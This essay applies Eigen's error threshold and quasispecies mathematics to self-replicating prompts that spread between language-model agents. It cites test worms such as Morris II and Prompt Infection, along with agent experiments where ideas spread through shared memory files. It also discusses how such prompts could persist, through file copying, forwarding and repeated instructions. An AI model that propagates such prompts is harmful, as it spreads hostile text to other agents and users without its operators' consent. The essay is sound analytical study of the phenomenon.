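# Eigen's Error Threshold and Self-Replicating Prompts: How Much Copying Noise Can a Lineage Survive?

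## How a prompt gets copied from one model to the next

A self-replicating prompt is a text that leads the language model reading it to produce or pass on the same text, or one much like it. It spreads when a second model reads the result and does the same. Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes inside computers, see such texts as a possible case of evolution outside biology. Security researchers see them as potential worms, and have built test versions such as Morris II and Prompt Infection to learn how far one would spread. Both groups find that language models often reword what they pass on. The chemist Manfred Eigen argued in 1971 that copying errors limit how much information natural selection can preserve in molecules that copy themselves. Whether a similar limit applies to prompts depends first on how they are copied.

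### Tokens, prompts and agents

A language model handles text as a string of tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or, in some systems, a single byte. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one, adds it to the string and runs the model again, so the text grows one token at a time (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024, *From Text to Life*). The prompt is the text the model starts from.

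In ordinary use, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Nisioti and colleagues point out that its internal state depends entirely on the current contents of its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can take in at once. Anything that is to last longer has to be stored as text outside the model and return in a later prompt. It makes sense to compare prompts with genes because, short of retraining, text is the only thing one conversation can pass on to another.

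Engineers at the AI company Anthropic define agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop" in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The model's output includes a request, for instance to search the web or run a command. Software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, and the model runs again. Long tasks overflow the window, so agents keep notes. The lead agent in Anthropic's system saves its plan to memory at the start because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

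An agent's memory is often a text file. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread among agents, used coding teams of six agents that shared a workspace. Five of them could read and write files, run system commands, send private messages to the others and keep notes in a file called MEMORY.md. The sixth, seeded with the idea to be spread, could only send messages. Before a run ended, the agents received a warning that their context was about to be lost and had one last turn to write something down. Text saved in such a file can reach every later session that loads it. A prompt's host model is the language model, or the agent built on it, that reads the self-replicating prompt and passes it on. Each passage from one host to the next counts as one generation, or hop.

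### From quines to prompts

The idea of a text that reproduces itself is older than language models. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. Writing one looks impossible at first, because a program that contained a full copy of itself would need a copy inside that copy, and so on without end. The way out is to store a template of the program once and use it twice. In the programming language Python, one line is enough:

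`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part between the quotation marks is the template, and `%r` marks a slot in it. The command at the end fills the slot with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign prints as a single one, and the output is the same line, character for character.

The mathematician John von Neumann found this plan in the 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build the offspring and then copies into it (Hintze, *Self-Replicating Language Models*, 2026). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) matches the pieces of a Python quine to the pieces of von Neumann's machine one by one.

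Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described another property of quines in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A self-reproducing program can carry any amount of "excess baggage" that plays no part in the copying. Even a comment, which the computer skips, is copied too. Thompson used this to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The back door reinserted itself whenever the compiler compiled its own source, although that source contained no trace of it. A self-replicating prompt could carry baggage in the same way, and security researchers worry about that baggage. However, nothing in the spreading process checks whether the baggage arrives intact.

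A Python quine reproduces itself exactly because the interpreter follows fixed rules. A language model is less predictable. In *An English Quine*, the mathematician Tanya Khovanova (2023) describes setting her students the puzzle of writing a quine in English and trying some answers on ChatGPT. Given "Write this sentence," ChatGPT asked which sentence to write. She also tried "hello," which a person might simply return, but ChatGPT replied with a longer greeting and an offer of help. It did repeat the solution Khovanova had in mind from the start.

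*Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, by Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, treats the model as a function M that turns a prompt x into a response M(x). A prompt replicates when M(x) is the same as x, and the paper distinguishes three standards of sameness. The strictest requires the same tokens in the same order. A looser one compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. The loosest requires only the same meaning, which can be judged by how close the embeddings are, by a person or by another model. A quine must meet the strictest standard, but a prompt can spread without meeting it.

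### Writing out, forwarding and file copying

A text can get from one host to the next in three ways, and they differ greatly in how much damage they do.

The model may write the text out again, generating every token afresh. A paragraph of 300 tokens then takes 300 separate draws, any of which can go wrong. The output may be word for word, as with the puzzle answer that ChatGPT repeated, or reworded. In a harmless example of rewording, Stenzel and colleagues gave Mistral, a model with seven billion parameters, a question about AI taking over the world, then fed each reply back to it as the next prompt. After more than a hundred rounds, the model was producing the same uplifting statement about ethical collaboration each time, but in slightly different words, such as "essential" in one round and "vital" in the next.

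Alternatively, the software around the models may store the text and forward it unchanged. LangGraph is a toolkit for building systems in which a supervising model hands out work to other agents. According to a reply to DataNoob0723's forum question, *How to make a sub-agent to respond to the user's question*, a worker agent's answer can go straight to the user, so the supervisor need not generate it again. Shared memory can also pass on hostile text unchanged. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that some earlier self-spreading attacks travelled through a common store that keeps incoming text verbatim, and that in those cases "the architecture does the copying".

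An agent may also move the text as a file. If someone asks an agent to back up a collection of recipes, it can issue the system's copy command with the names of the file and the backup folder. The model writes perhaps a dozen tokens, whether the file holds one recipe or ten thousand, and the operating system copies the file byte for byte. If the model gets one of those tokens wrong, the command fails or copies the wrong file, but the error doesn't change the text of the recipes.

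Only writing a prompt out again makes the kind of errors that Eigen's theory deals with, which are small, random changes to single units of a text that the next copy inherits. File copying makes practically none. Hintze concludes that when language models copy the files holding their own parameters, the copies are exact, so selection has no new variants to choose from and the lineage does not evolve. Forwarding can lose text, but it loses whole pieces, and where the cuts fall depends on the software's settings. A retrieval system may fetch only the chunks that best match a query, and an overlong context loses whatever lies past the limit. A text that is forwarded or copied as a file therefore faces other obstacles, chiefly that the next host may not act on it.

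In practice the three ways mix. An agent that reads a file and then saves its text through a writing tool has written the text out token by token, even though the log shows only file operations. Most of the agents in the coding teams of Papadopoulos and colleagues could either copy a file with a system command or write it out themselves. A memory file may also keep a text unchanged for months until an agent reads it and paraphrases it to another agent. One such step per generation is enough to reintroduce errors.

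### Sampling and rephrasing

When a model writes a text out, errors have two sources. One is the random draw. For each possible next token v, the model computes a score z_v, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible tokens w, and τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, while a high one spreads it out. If there are only two candidates and the correct token scores 5 points more than the wrong one, the software picks the wrong token about once in 150 draws at temperature 1, once in 13 at temperature 2, and once in 22,000 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which removes random error but makes a mistake certain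 if that token is wrong.

Hintze's experiments show the effect of randomly drawing tokens when almost nothing else interferes. He worked with very small models that had each learned to produce a single text, a 1,791-byte program that trains the next model on that same program. In each of three generations the software sampled 20 copies at temperature 1, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact. The errors in the rest were all substitutions, and every one was fatal, since almost any change breaks a program. In one copy the file name "offspring.model" came out as "ox.tering.model", and the next step could not find the file. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer never executes. This time a copy with "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment survived. All 20 of its offspring carried the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those, so a sampling error can be inherited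 like a mutation. The numbers do not carry over to prompts copied by full-sized commercial models, because these texts were not prompts and the models were tiny and had memorised a single text. The mechanism should carry over, because commercial models also draw their tokens one at a time.

The other source is the further training that companies give their models to make them helpful assistants, which answer a message instead of repeating it, as in ChatGPT's reply to "hello". Stenzel and colleagues suggest that this training "likely" pushes models to rephrase their input slightly, which would explain why Mistral kept swapping words. They did not test the explanation, for instance by running the same model without the training, so it remains a plausible guess. Summarising changes a text more, and some systems are designed to do it. In Anthropic's research system, the subagents condense their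 findings before handing them to the lead agent, which could not take in everything they read. A text that passed through such a system would come out shorter, and would probably lose its exact wording first.

Random errors fall in different places in different copies, so among enough copies some are still exact, and selection can favour those. A model's habit changes every copy in the same way and may leave no exact copy to favour. Stenzel and colleagues saw a small example when they had two small models take turns rewriting a shared pool of texts. One model put a space in front of everything it produced, and the other removed the trailing space and added a line break. The texts came to agree in content but settled about two character edits apart, and more rounds did not bring them closer. A habit can also become harmless, since a text that already has the form a model tends to produce will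 pass through that model unchanged. But by then the model's habits have shaped the text, and whatever the original author put into it may be gone.

If models reword a prompt each time they pass it on, it may lose too much information to evolve by selection and turn into the models' own stock phrases within a few generations. Three things could reduce this loss. The prompt can ask the model to copy it word for word, though a model that paraphrases this instruction may pass on a weaker one. The prompt can also repeat its important parts, so that an error in one place leaves another copy intact. Finally, more capable models may copy more accurately when a prompt asks them to.

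Early evidence on how a model's capability affects copying is mixed. Stenzel and colleagues had three models talk to themselves without asking them to copy anything. The half-billion-parameter Qwen typically fell into exact repetition after 13 steps, while Mistral, the largest, took about 191. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the more capable models in their experiments tended to resist harmful self-spreading messages, though those models also differed in other ways. The models best able to copy a prompt exactly may also be the least likely to pass it on.

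## Eigen's error threshold, derived with numbers

Selection can keep a sequence intact only if it removes faulty copies faster than copying produces them. Eigen worked out how long a sequence can be before selection fails to do this. He was studying the self-copying molecules with which, on a common hypothesis, life began. The usual candidate is RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, whose order carries information much as the order of letters does. A longer chain can carry more information, but it also has more places where copying can go wrong.

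### One master and its variants

In the simplest model, one master sequence reproduces fastest, and all other sequences, called variants, reproduce at the same slower rate. Biologists call this the single-peak landscape because they picture reproduction rates as heights above a map of all possible sequences. The master's superiority, σ, is its reproduction rate divided by the average rate of its variants. With σ = 10, the master makes ten copies in the time a variant takes to make one.

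The error rate u is the chance that copying gets one unit wrong in one generation. The length L is the number of units that must be right for the sequence to keep its advantage. Units that make no difference to reproduction do not count towards L, and selection does not protect them. If errors are independent of one another, the chance that a whole copy is right, called the fidelity, is

Q = (1 − u)^L

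With an error rate of 0.01 and a length of 100, Q is 0.37, so 63 copies in 100 contain at least one error.

A faulty copy of the master is a variant. A faulty copy of a variant is nearly always another variant, because restoring the master requires the right substitution at each wrong base. At the same error rate, copying a variant with one wrong base in 100 restores the master about once in 800 attempts. With two wrong bases, the figure is about once in 240,000. The simplest model ignores these back mutations.

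Now let x be the master's share of the population, and measure all rates in units of the variants' rate. The master makes copies at rate σ, and a fraction Q of them are exact. The variants make copies at rate 1. The average rate over the whole population is σx + (1 − x), which equals 1 + (σ − 1)x. The master's share grows when it makes exact copies of itself faster than this average, and shrinks when it makes them more slowly:

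dx/dt = x · [σQ − 1 − (σ − 1)x]

The share stops changing when the bracket is zero, which gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) starts from equivalent equations for a reactor in which a steady outflow keeps the number of molecules constant. With σ = 10, u = 0.01 and L = 100, σQ is 3.66 and the master settles at 2.66/9, or about 30 per cent of the population. As a check, the average reproduction rate is then 1 + 9 × 0.30, or about 3.7, which matches σQ, the rate at which the master makes exact copies.

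The share is positive only if σQ is greater than 1, and the error threshold is the point where σQ = 1. When σQ is below 1, the variants multiply faster than the master produces exact copies of itself, and the master's share falls to zero however large it was at the start. With a length of 300 and the other numbers unchanged, σQ is 0.49. If the population starts with only masters and reproduces in separate generations, the master's share is 4.9 per cent after one generation, 1.7 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three. It then roughly halves each generation.

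### How long a sequence can be

Solving σ(1 − u)^L = 1 for L gives ln σ / −ln(1 − u). For small error rates −ln(1 − u) is close to u, so the limit is

L ≈ ln σ / u

With σ = 10 and u = 0.01, the approximation gives 230. The exact expression gives 229.1, so the longest sequence that selection can keep has 229 units. The table gives the exact limit, in whole units, for other values.

| Superiority σ | u = 0.1 | u = 0.01 | u = 0.001 |
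|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 9 | 95 |
| 2 | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 10 | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 100 | 43 | 458 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 687 | 6,904 |

Cutting the error rate tenfold allows a sequence ten times as long. Raising the master's superiority σ tenfold has a smaller effect because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ. At an error rate of 0.01, going from 10 to 100 adds 229 units, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds another 229. A master with a superiority of 10 would need a superiority of ten billion to gain as much as it would from a tenfold cut in errors. Superiority matters more when the master is barely ahead of its variants, because ln σ is then close to σ − 1 and doubling a small advantage nearly doubles the limit. Even so, a master that reproduces 10 per cent faster than its variants can keep just 9 units at an error rate of 0.01.

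The master becomes rare well before it disappears. In the example with σ = 10 and u = 0.01, its share is 56 per cent at a length of 50, 30 per cent at 100, 3.8 per cent at 200 and 1.1 per cent at 220. At 229 it is about one copy in 8,500. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare this to walking down from mountains to a plain, where the descent is gradual but no trace of the mountains remains at the end. The usual name for losing the master, "error catastrophe", suggests a more sudden loss.

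### The quasispecies

Below the threshold, selection maintains a mixture of the master and the variants that copying errors keep producing. Eigen and Peter Schuster later named this mixture a quasispecies. Some authors use the word only when the master is rare, but the mathematics is the same either way.

The population stays centred on the master even when the master is rare. At a length of 200, the example population is 96 per cent variants and multiplies at an average rate of 1.34. A line of variants left to itself multiplies at rate 1, so its share of the population shrinks and new faulty copies of the master replace it. Every variant's ancestry, traced back far enough, leads to a master. The average variant carries about eight errors, but these fall in different places in different variants, so the most common unit at each position is still the master's. A researcher could therefore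 reconstruct the master from a sample that contained no exact copy of it.

Beyond the threshold, the master sequence no longer replenishes the cloud of mutants around it. Errors accumulate over generations until the population no longer resembles the master and drifts through the space of possible sequences.

RNA viruses, which mutate fast, provide some evidence for such clouds. Bull and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burch and Chao isolated an unusually fast-reproducing specimen of φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, and grew it under unchanged conditions. Its descendants reproduced more slowly, declining to the level of the culture it came from. The theory predicts this if the specimen was a rare fast type that produced the usual cloud of slower variants. Variation in a virus population is weaker evidence, because different variants may be adapted to different parts of the host's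 body.

### Eigen's paradox

Living cells copy their genes far more accurately than chemistry alone would, because enzymes do the copying and correct mistakes. Those enzymes need long genes. A protein of 300 amino acids needs 900 bases, three for each amino acid. At an error rate of 0.01 and a superiority of 10, selection can keep only 229 bases. To keep 900, the error rate would have to be below 0.0026. An early replicator would have had to copy itself about four times as accurately before it could keep a gene for more accurate copying. This problem, that accurate copying needs enzymes whose genes are too long to survive inaccurate copying, is Eigen's paradox. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the error rates or superiorities of the first replicators, but a limit of around 100 bases is a common estimate.

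In *Error thresholds for self- and cross-specific enzymatic replication*, the physicists Obermayer and Frey (2010) explain that even a good copying enzyme leaves σ unchanged if it copies any sequence it meets, because the variants benefit as much as the master does. They modelled RNA enzymes that copy a sequence better the more it resembles their own. In their model, even a weak preference of this kind kept a population gathered around a master.

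The threshold then behaves differently, because the master's copying rate depends on how many masters there are to do the copying. Obermayer and Frey give a formula for the extreme case, in which an enzyme helps only exact copies of itself. Suppose a sequence copies at rate 1 without help and at rate 10 in a population entirely of masters. Their formula then requires Q to be at least 0.48, compared with 0.1 in Eigen's model with σ = 10. At an error rate of 0.01, this reduces the longest sustainable sequence from 229 units to 72. The master still makes up 24 per cent of the population at the threshold but disappears just beyond it, because having fewer masters slows copying, which reduces their number further. Eigen's formula can therefore greatly overestimate the sustainable length when a sequence relies on other copies of itself to reproduce well.

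### Losing the information and dying out

The error threshold compares the master with its variants, so it does not determine whether the whole population grows or shrinks. That depends on absolute numbers. The transmission number R is the average number of new hosts that take up a sequence from one host, whether or not it was copied exactly. Of these, RQ receive an exact copy. The extinction threshold is RQ = 1. Below it, each host carrying the master passes on fewer than one exact copy on average, and the lineage dies out if faulty copies cannot sustain themselves either.

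Two lineages with the same superiority of 10 can have opposite outcomes. Suppose the master reaches 20 new hosts and each variant reaches 2. At an error rate of 0.01, selection can no longer maintain the master once the length passes 229, but the variants keep doubling every generation, so the population grows without the master's information. Now suppose the master reaches 5 new hosts and each variant reaches only half a host on average. The variants cannot sustain themselves, so the lineage dies out if the master produces fewer than one exact copy per generation. At the same error rate, this happens once the length passes 160, before it reaches the error threshold of 229. In this model, the error threshold comes first as length increases if the variants' own transmission number is above 1, and extinction comes first if it is below 1.

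Bull and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model of two types, in which miscopied offspring of the slower type die. In one of their examples, the faster type produces 3 offspring and the slower type 2, but the faster type loses twice as large a fraction of its offspring to errors. When the faster type loses half its offspring and the slower type a quarter, each has 1.5 good offspring left. This is the error threshold, and at higher error rates the slower type takes over. The population dies out only when the slower type loses half its offspring.

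The error and extinction thresholds are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, present the limit ln σ / u as Eigen's condition, but they assume that a single error kills the copy and take σ to be the number of offspring, so their condition is really the extinction threshold. They simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with two offspring each and an error rate of 0.01. By the exact formula, a population with a sequence length of 68 grows by about 1 per cent per generation, while one with a length of 69 shrinks by 0.03 per cent and one with a length of 71 shrinks by 2 per cent. The decline at 69 showed in their simulation only after very many generations.

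The confusion matters in medicine. Some antiviral drugs, such as ribavirin, raise a virus's mutation rate until the infection dies out, and researchers have often described this as pushing the virus over the error threshold. Bull and colleagues argue that it is extinction rather than an error threshold, as does the evolutionary biologist Wilke (2005) in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*. Wilke points out that most models of the error threshold hold population size constant, so the population cannot die out at any error rate and the models cannot explain a cure. Wilke warns that the confusion could lead to poor treatment decisions.

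### Harmless errors and flat peaks

Eigen's simplest model treats any error in the L units as fatal to the master's advantage. Real molecules are more forgiving. Ribozymes are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions as enzymes do, and many of them need particular bases at only some positions. Biologists call a change that leaves reproduction as it was neutral. If a fraction λ of the errors in a sequence are neutral, the damaging errors occur at rate u(1 − λ), and the limit rises to

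L ≈ ln σ / [u(1 − λ)]

Here L counts every position where some change would do damage, even if other changes there are harmless. With σ = 10 and u = 0.01, the limit rises from about 230 units to about 920 if three in four errors are neutral.

In 2005, Kun, Santos and Szathmáry applied this idea to laboratory data on mutated ribozymes. They estimated that an early organism made of RNA could keep more than 7,000 bases if copying got one base in a thousand wrong. In the formula above, with a superiority of 10, a limit that high requires about two in three errors to be neutral. Bull and colleagues attribute the estimate in part to the large number of neutral changes that the ribozyme data implied. According to Obermayer and Frey, computer simulations of how RNA folds support the same conclusion. The estimate eases Eigen's paradox but doesn't resolve it, because an error rate of 0.001 already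 requires fairly good copying.

When some mutations are neutral, selection preserves the function but lets the exact sequence drift among all those that perform it equally well. In Wilke's simulations, evolving proteins settled into sequences that tolerated mutation well, but they kept changing faster than proteins that had not settled into such sequences. A researcher looking for one stable master sequence would have found none, even though selection was working.

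Tolerating occasional errors helps survival in a similar way. Velten and colleagues extended their model to organisms that survive one error in each round of copying but die from two. With two offspring and an error rate of 0.01, their approximate formula raises the longest viable sequence from 69 units to 118, and solving their condition without the approximation gives 167. However, the model treats a survivor with one error as undamaged in the next generation, so a population can grow while its sequences drift steadily away from the original.

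High error rates can also favour a slower sequence over a faster one. Suppose one sequence reproduces 10 times as fast as the background population and needs 200 units copied correctly, while another reproduces only 5 times as fast but needs 100. At an error rate of 0.005, the first makes exact copies at a rate of 3.7 and the second at 3.0, so the first prevails. At 0.01 the rates are 1.3 and 1.8, and the second prevails. The two are equal at an error rate of about 0.0069. This effect is called survival of the flattest, because on a map of reproduction rates the slower sequence sits on a broad, low plateau and the faster one on a narrow peak. At 0.01 the faster sequence has not crossed its own error threshold, since 1.3 is still greater than 1, so it would persist if the slower one were absent.

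Tejero and colleagues argue that Eigen's error threshold is a case of survival of the flattest. The variants in the single-peak model form a vast plateau, where copying errors do no harm because a miscopied variant is just another variant. In the example with a length of 300, the variants reproduce about twice as fast as the master makes exact copies of itself, so selection favours them. Describing the threshold as the point where mutation defeats selection is therefore misleading, because selection still operates there. They conclude that there can be no error threshold without such a plateau.

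More complicated landscapes can have several plateaus and several thresholds, so a population can lose its information in stages. Bull and colleagues calculated an example with 40 positions, in which reproduction slowed in steps as errors accumulated. One plateau covered 1 to 4 errors, the next 5 to 14 and another 15 to 31. As the error rate rose, the population moved from the perfect sequence straight to the plateau of 5 to 14 errors, and then to the plateau of 15 to 31. It did not settle on the first plateau at any error rate, because that plateau was too narrow for its small reproductive advantage.

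### Lethal errors and finite populations

The main dispute over the theory also depends on whether variants can escape the harm errors do. If errors killed the offspring of variants as readily as they spoil those of the master, both would lose the same fraction, and the master would stay ahead at every error rate low enough for anything to survive. In his 2005 review, Wilke went further. Citing a 1993 proof by Wagner and Krall, he argued that an error threshold requires the complete absence of lethal mutants. Viruses have many lethal mutants, so by this argument the threshold would be irrelevant to them.

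Two years later, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) gave a counterexample in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*. Wagner and Krall had assumed that sequences form a single chain, in which each can mutate only into its neighbour. Real sequences have many neighbours, and one round of copying can make several errors. When a variant with one wrong unit is copied, that unit can be corrected while another is miscopied, which leaves the copy no worse off than the variant. Any error in copying the master produces a worse sequence, so errors still harm the master more than its variants, even when most mutants die.

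Takeuchi and Hogeweg then calculated what happens to sequences of 50 units, each with two possible values, when every error slows reproduction by 1 per cent. They found a sharp threshold when 95 per cent of mutants were lethal, but no sharp threshold when none were. In a printed reply, Wilke accepted that Wagner and Krall's result does not carry over to realistic spaces of sequences. He maintained that the existence and position of a threshold depend on the landscape, which the calculation also supports.

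The population still lost its information without a threshold. When there were no lethal mutants, it moved smoothly away from the fittest sequence as the error rate rose, and it had spread over all possible sequences long before copying became random. Lethal mutants moved this breakdown to a higher error rate and made it sudden. A lineage can therefore lose its information without crossing an error threshold in the strict sense, though papers differ on what that sense is. Tejero and colleagues found that most define the threshold as the loss of the master sequence, while others define it as the spreading of the population over all sequences or as a move to sturdier ones. These events coincide in the single-peak landscape but need not coincide in others. Bull and colleagues show that the threshold is no longer a strict point when back mutation keeps recreating the master in small numbers,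 though the difference hardly matters if back mutations are rare.

Eigen's equations describe an infinite population, but in a real one chance can remove a rare master. At a length of 229 in the main example, a population of 1,000 would contain an exact copy only about one time in eight. Wilke cites Nowak and Schuster's 1989 study of finite populations for the conclusion that the threshold's position depends only weakly on population size. Takeuchi and Hogeweg simulated about 100,000 sequences, far fewer than the 10^15 possible ones, and found a threshold somewhat lower than in the infinite case. At an error rate of 0.025, between the finite and infinite thresholds, the population switched at random between descending from sequences close to the fittest and from nearly random ones.

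A small population can also lose its master well below the threshold. If back mutation never recreates the master, chance will eventually eliminate the last copy, then the last copy with one error, and so on. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. Unlike the error threshold, it disappears in an infinite population. As a rule of thumb, Bull and colleagues say the theory of infinite populations is a fair guide only when the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is well above 1. If the product is far below 1, each new mutant takes over or vanishes before the next one appears, so no cloud of mutants forms.

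Wilke argues that Eigen's theory is ordinary population genetics for asexual organisms, extended to high mutation rates. He shows that older equations for the balance between mutation and selection are special cases of Eigen's. The theory also assumes that a variant's rate of reproduction does not depend on how common the other variants are, an assumption that fails in Obermayer and Frey's model of enzymes. Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold. They thought the best chance of doing so was with RNA molecules evolving in a test tube, where researchers can control copying and selection.

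## Applying the threshold to prompts

Eigen's formula contains a length, an error rate and a ratio of reproduction rates, none of which is specific to chemistry. It should apply to any text that hosts copy with errors, once each quantity is clearly defined for that text. The quantities are fairly obvious for RNA, but defining them for prompts requires choices, and a different choice can change the prediction from certain loss to survival by a wide margin.

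### Units, errors and working copies

The table gives one workable translation.

| Quantity | For a self-copying molecule | For a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a base | a token |
| Error | a wrong base | a changed, missing or extra token |
| Working copy | a molecule that copies itself as fast as its parent | a text that recruits as many new hosts as its parent |
| Generation | one round of copying | one passage from host to host |
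| Superiority σ | the master's copying rate divided by the variants' average | the number of new hosts the master recruits divided by the variants' average |
| Transmission number R | copies made per molecule | new hosts that take up the text from one host |

The token is the natural unit because models write text one token at a time. But different models split the same text differently, so a prompt may be 500 tokens long for one host and 550 for another. This changes u and L but not the fidelity Q. For example, if a text has four bytes per token, measuring in bytes instead of tokens makes L four times as large and u about a quarter as large.

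To count errors, a researcher first has to align the copy with its parent, because otherwise one missing word could make every later position look wrong. Stenzel and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The same count works for tokens. In Eigen's simplest model, sequences have a fixed length and every error replaces one unit with another. Language models also condense and elaborate, so the prompts in a lineage can get shorter over time, which leaves fewer units to copy.

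Deciding whether a copy works is harder. In one set of experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues passed ideas along chains of agents and had a language model inspect the files each agent left behind. They normally counted an agent as infected only if its files substantially reflected the original content and contained directives likely to make the agent spread it. To see how an ideology changed along the chain, they dropped the content requirement and counted any agent whose files were likely to be passed on. A garbled text could therefore count as a failed copy under the first rule and a working copy under the second.

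They also give a rule of thumb for growth. If each contact infects a new agent with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others, or more than five when p = 0.2. The number of contacts multiplied by p corresponds to RQ, the number of working copies per host, so the rule restates the extinction threshold. This product does not give R separately, because an agent that took up the idea but wrote it down badly would count as uninfected. A low p can therefore mean that hosts refuse the text or that they garble it.

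Superiority, σ, also depends on whether damaged prompts still spread. If they recruit nobody, the variants' average is zero, σ has no finite value, and the lineage faces only the extinction threshold. A prompt that reaches 3 hosts with a fidelity of 0.67 then leaves about 2 working copies per generation and grows, while one that reaches 1.2 hosts at the same fidelity leaves about 0.8 and dies out. The error threshold matters when damaged copies still spread and can crowd out the original. Both situations seem possible for prompts.

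### Three standards of sameness

An error is a difference between a copy and its parent, so the error rate depends on which differences count. Section one introduced the standards that Stenzel and colleagues distinguish: the same tokens, the same embedding or the same meaning. Their embedding standard requires identical vectors, which different strings can share. For meaning, they suggest a cutoff on the cosine similarity of the two vectors a and b:

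cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The choice of standard decided the outcome for Mistral, the largest of the three models Stenzel and colleagues tested. They counted a text as self-replicating only if at least four identical versions appeared at regular intervals. Mistral's outputs reached three and then often changed by a word or two, so they kept failing the token standard although they had met the standard of meaning long before. The space and line break that the two smaller models kept adding and removing would likewise count as errors in every generation by the token standard but not by the others.

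Biologists face the same choice with RNA, because many sequences fold into the same shape. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, report thresholds for two real ribozymes under both standards. If the exact sequence has to survive, the highest tolerable error rates are 0.033 for the first and 0.042 for the second. If only the shape has to survive, they are 0.053 and 0.144. Requiring only the shape therefore raises the limit by about 60 per cent for the first ribozyme and more than threefold for the second, so there is no general conversion factor between the two standards.

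An RNA molecule's shape is only a proxy for its function. Szilágyi and colleagues note that the particular bases around the active site, where the chemistry happens, also matter, but they leave this out of their calculations. Similarly, closeness of meaning is only a proxy for a prompt's ability to spread. A summary reporting that a message urged its readers to forward it has nearly the same meaning as the message, but it contains no instruction for its own readers to follow. Dropping the word "not" changes one token and may reverse an instruction. An idea can also lose much of its meaning and keep spreading, as Papadopoulos and colleagues observed in some of their chains.

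Eigen's formula therefore depends on whether the copy recruits as many new hosts as its parent did, which none of the three standards measures. Finding out requires giving the copy to fresh hosts and counting how many new hosts it recruits, because comparing the two texts cannot settle the question. Similarity of meaning is an easier substitute, and it probably works best for small changes.

The result of a similarity test also depends on whether each copy is compared with its parent or with the founder of the lineage, because small changes between generations can add up to a large one. Suppose each copy has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its parent, which means the angle between the two vectors is about 18 degrees. If successive copies kept turning in the same direction, the fifth would be at 91 degrees to the founder, with a similarity of about zero. If each turn took a new and unrelated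 direction, the similarity to the founder would shrink by 5 per cent a generation and reach 0.36 after 20 generations.

### Two worked cases

The numbers below are hypothetical and show how the formula behaves. Later sections cover how accurately models copy in practice.

First, suppose that hosts write a prompt out almost word for word and get one token in 10,000 wrong. If the prompt needs 500 tokens to be right, then

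Q = 0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95

The master survives if σ exceeds 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so it must recruit at least about 5 per cent more hosts than its variants do. If it recruits 50 per cent more, it makes up 85 per cent of the population, and selection could maintain a prompt of up to about 4,050 tokens. At this error rate, the threshold hardly restricts prompts of ordinary length unless their wording gives them almost no advantage over their variants.

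Now suppose that hosts paraphrase a 200-token prompt, changing one token in five, so an average copy contains 40 changes. At the level of tokens, Q is 0.8^200, or about 4 × 10^−20. No feasible number of hosts would produce an exact copy, and the prompt would need a superiority above 10^19 to survive.

Many of those changes may be harmless, though. Section two used the approximate limit for sequences in which a fraction λ of errors are neutral. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derived the fidelity behind it. A unit does no damage if the host copies it correctly, with probability 1 − u, or changes it harmlessly, with probability λu. If the changes do not affect one another, the chance that the whole copy still works is

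Q = (1 − u + λu)^L = [1 − u(1 − λ)]^L

The effective error rate is u(1 − λ). If 99 per cent of the changes are neutral, it is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, Q is 0.998^200 ≈ 0.67, and σ need only exceed about 1.5. A lineage can then survive with the same hosts and the same amount of rewording that made survival impossible in the earlier calculation.

This result depends heavily on λ, as the table shows for the 200-token prompt with 40 changes per copy.

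| Share of changes that are neutral | Damaging changes per copy | Fidelity Q | Superiority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 4 × 10^−20 | above 10^19 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.018 | 57 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 98% | 0.8 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

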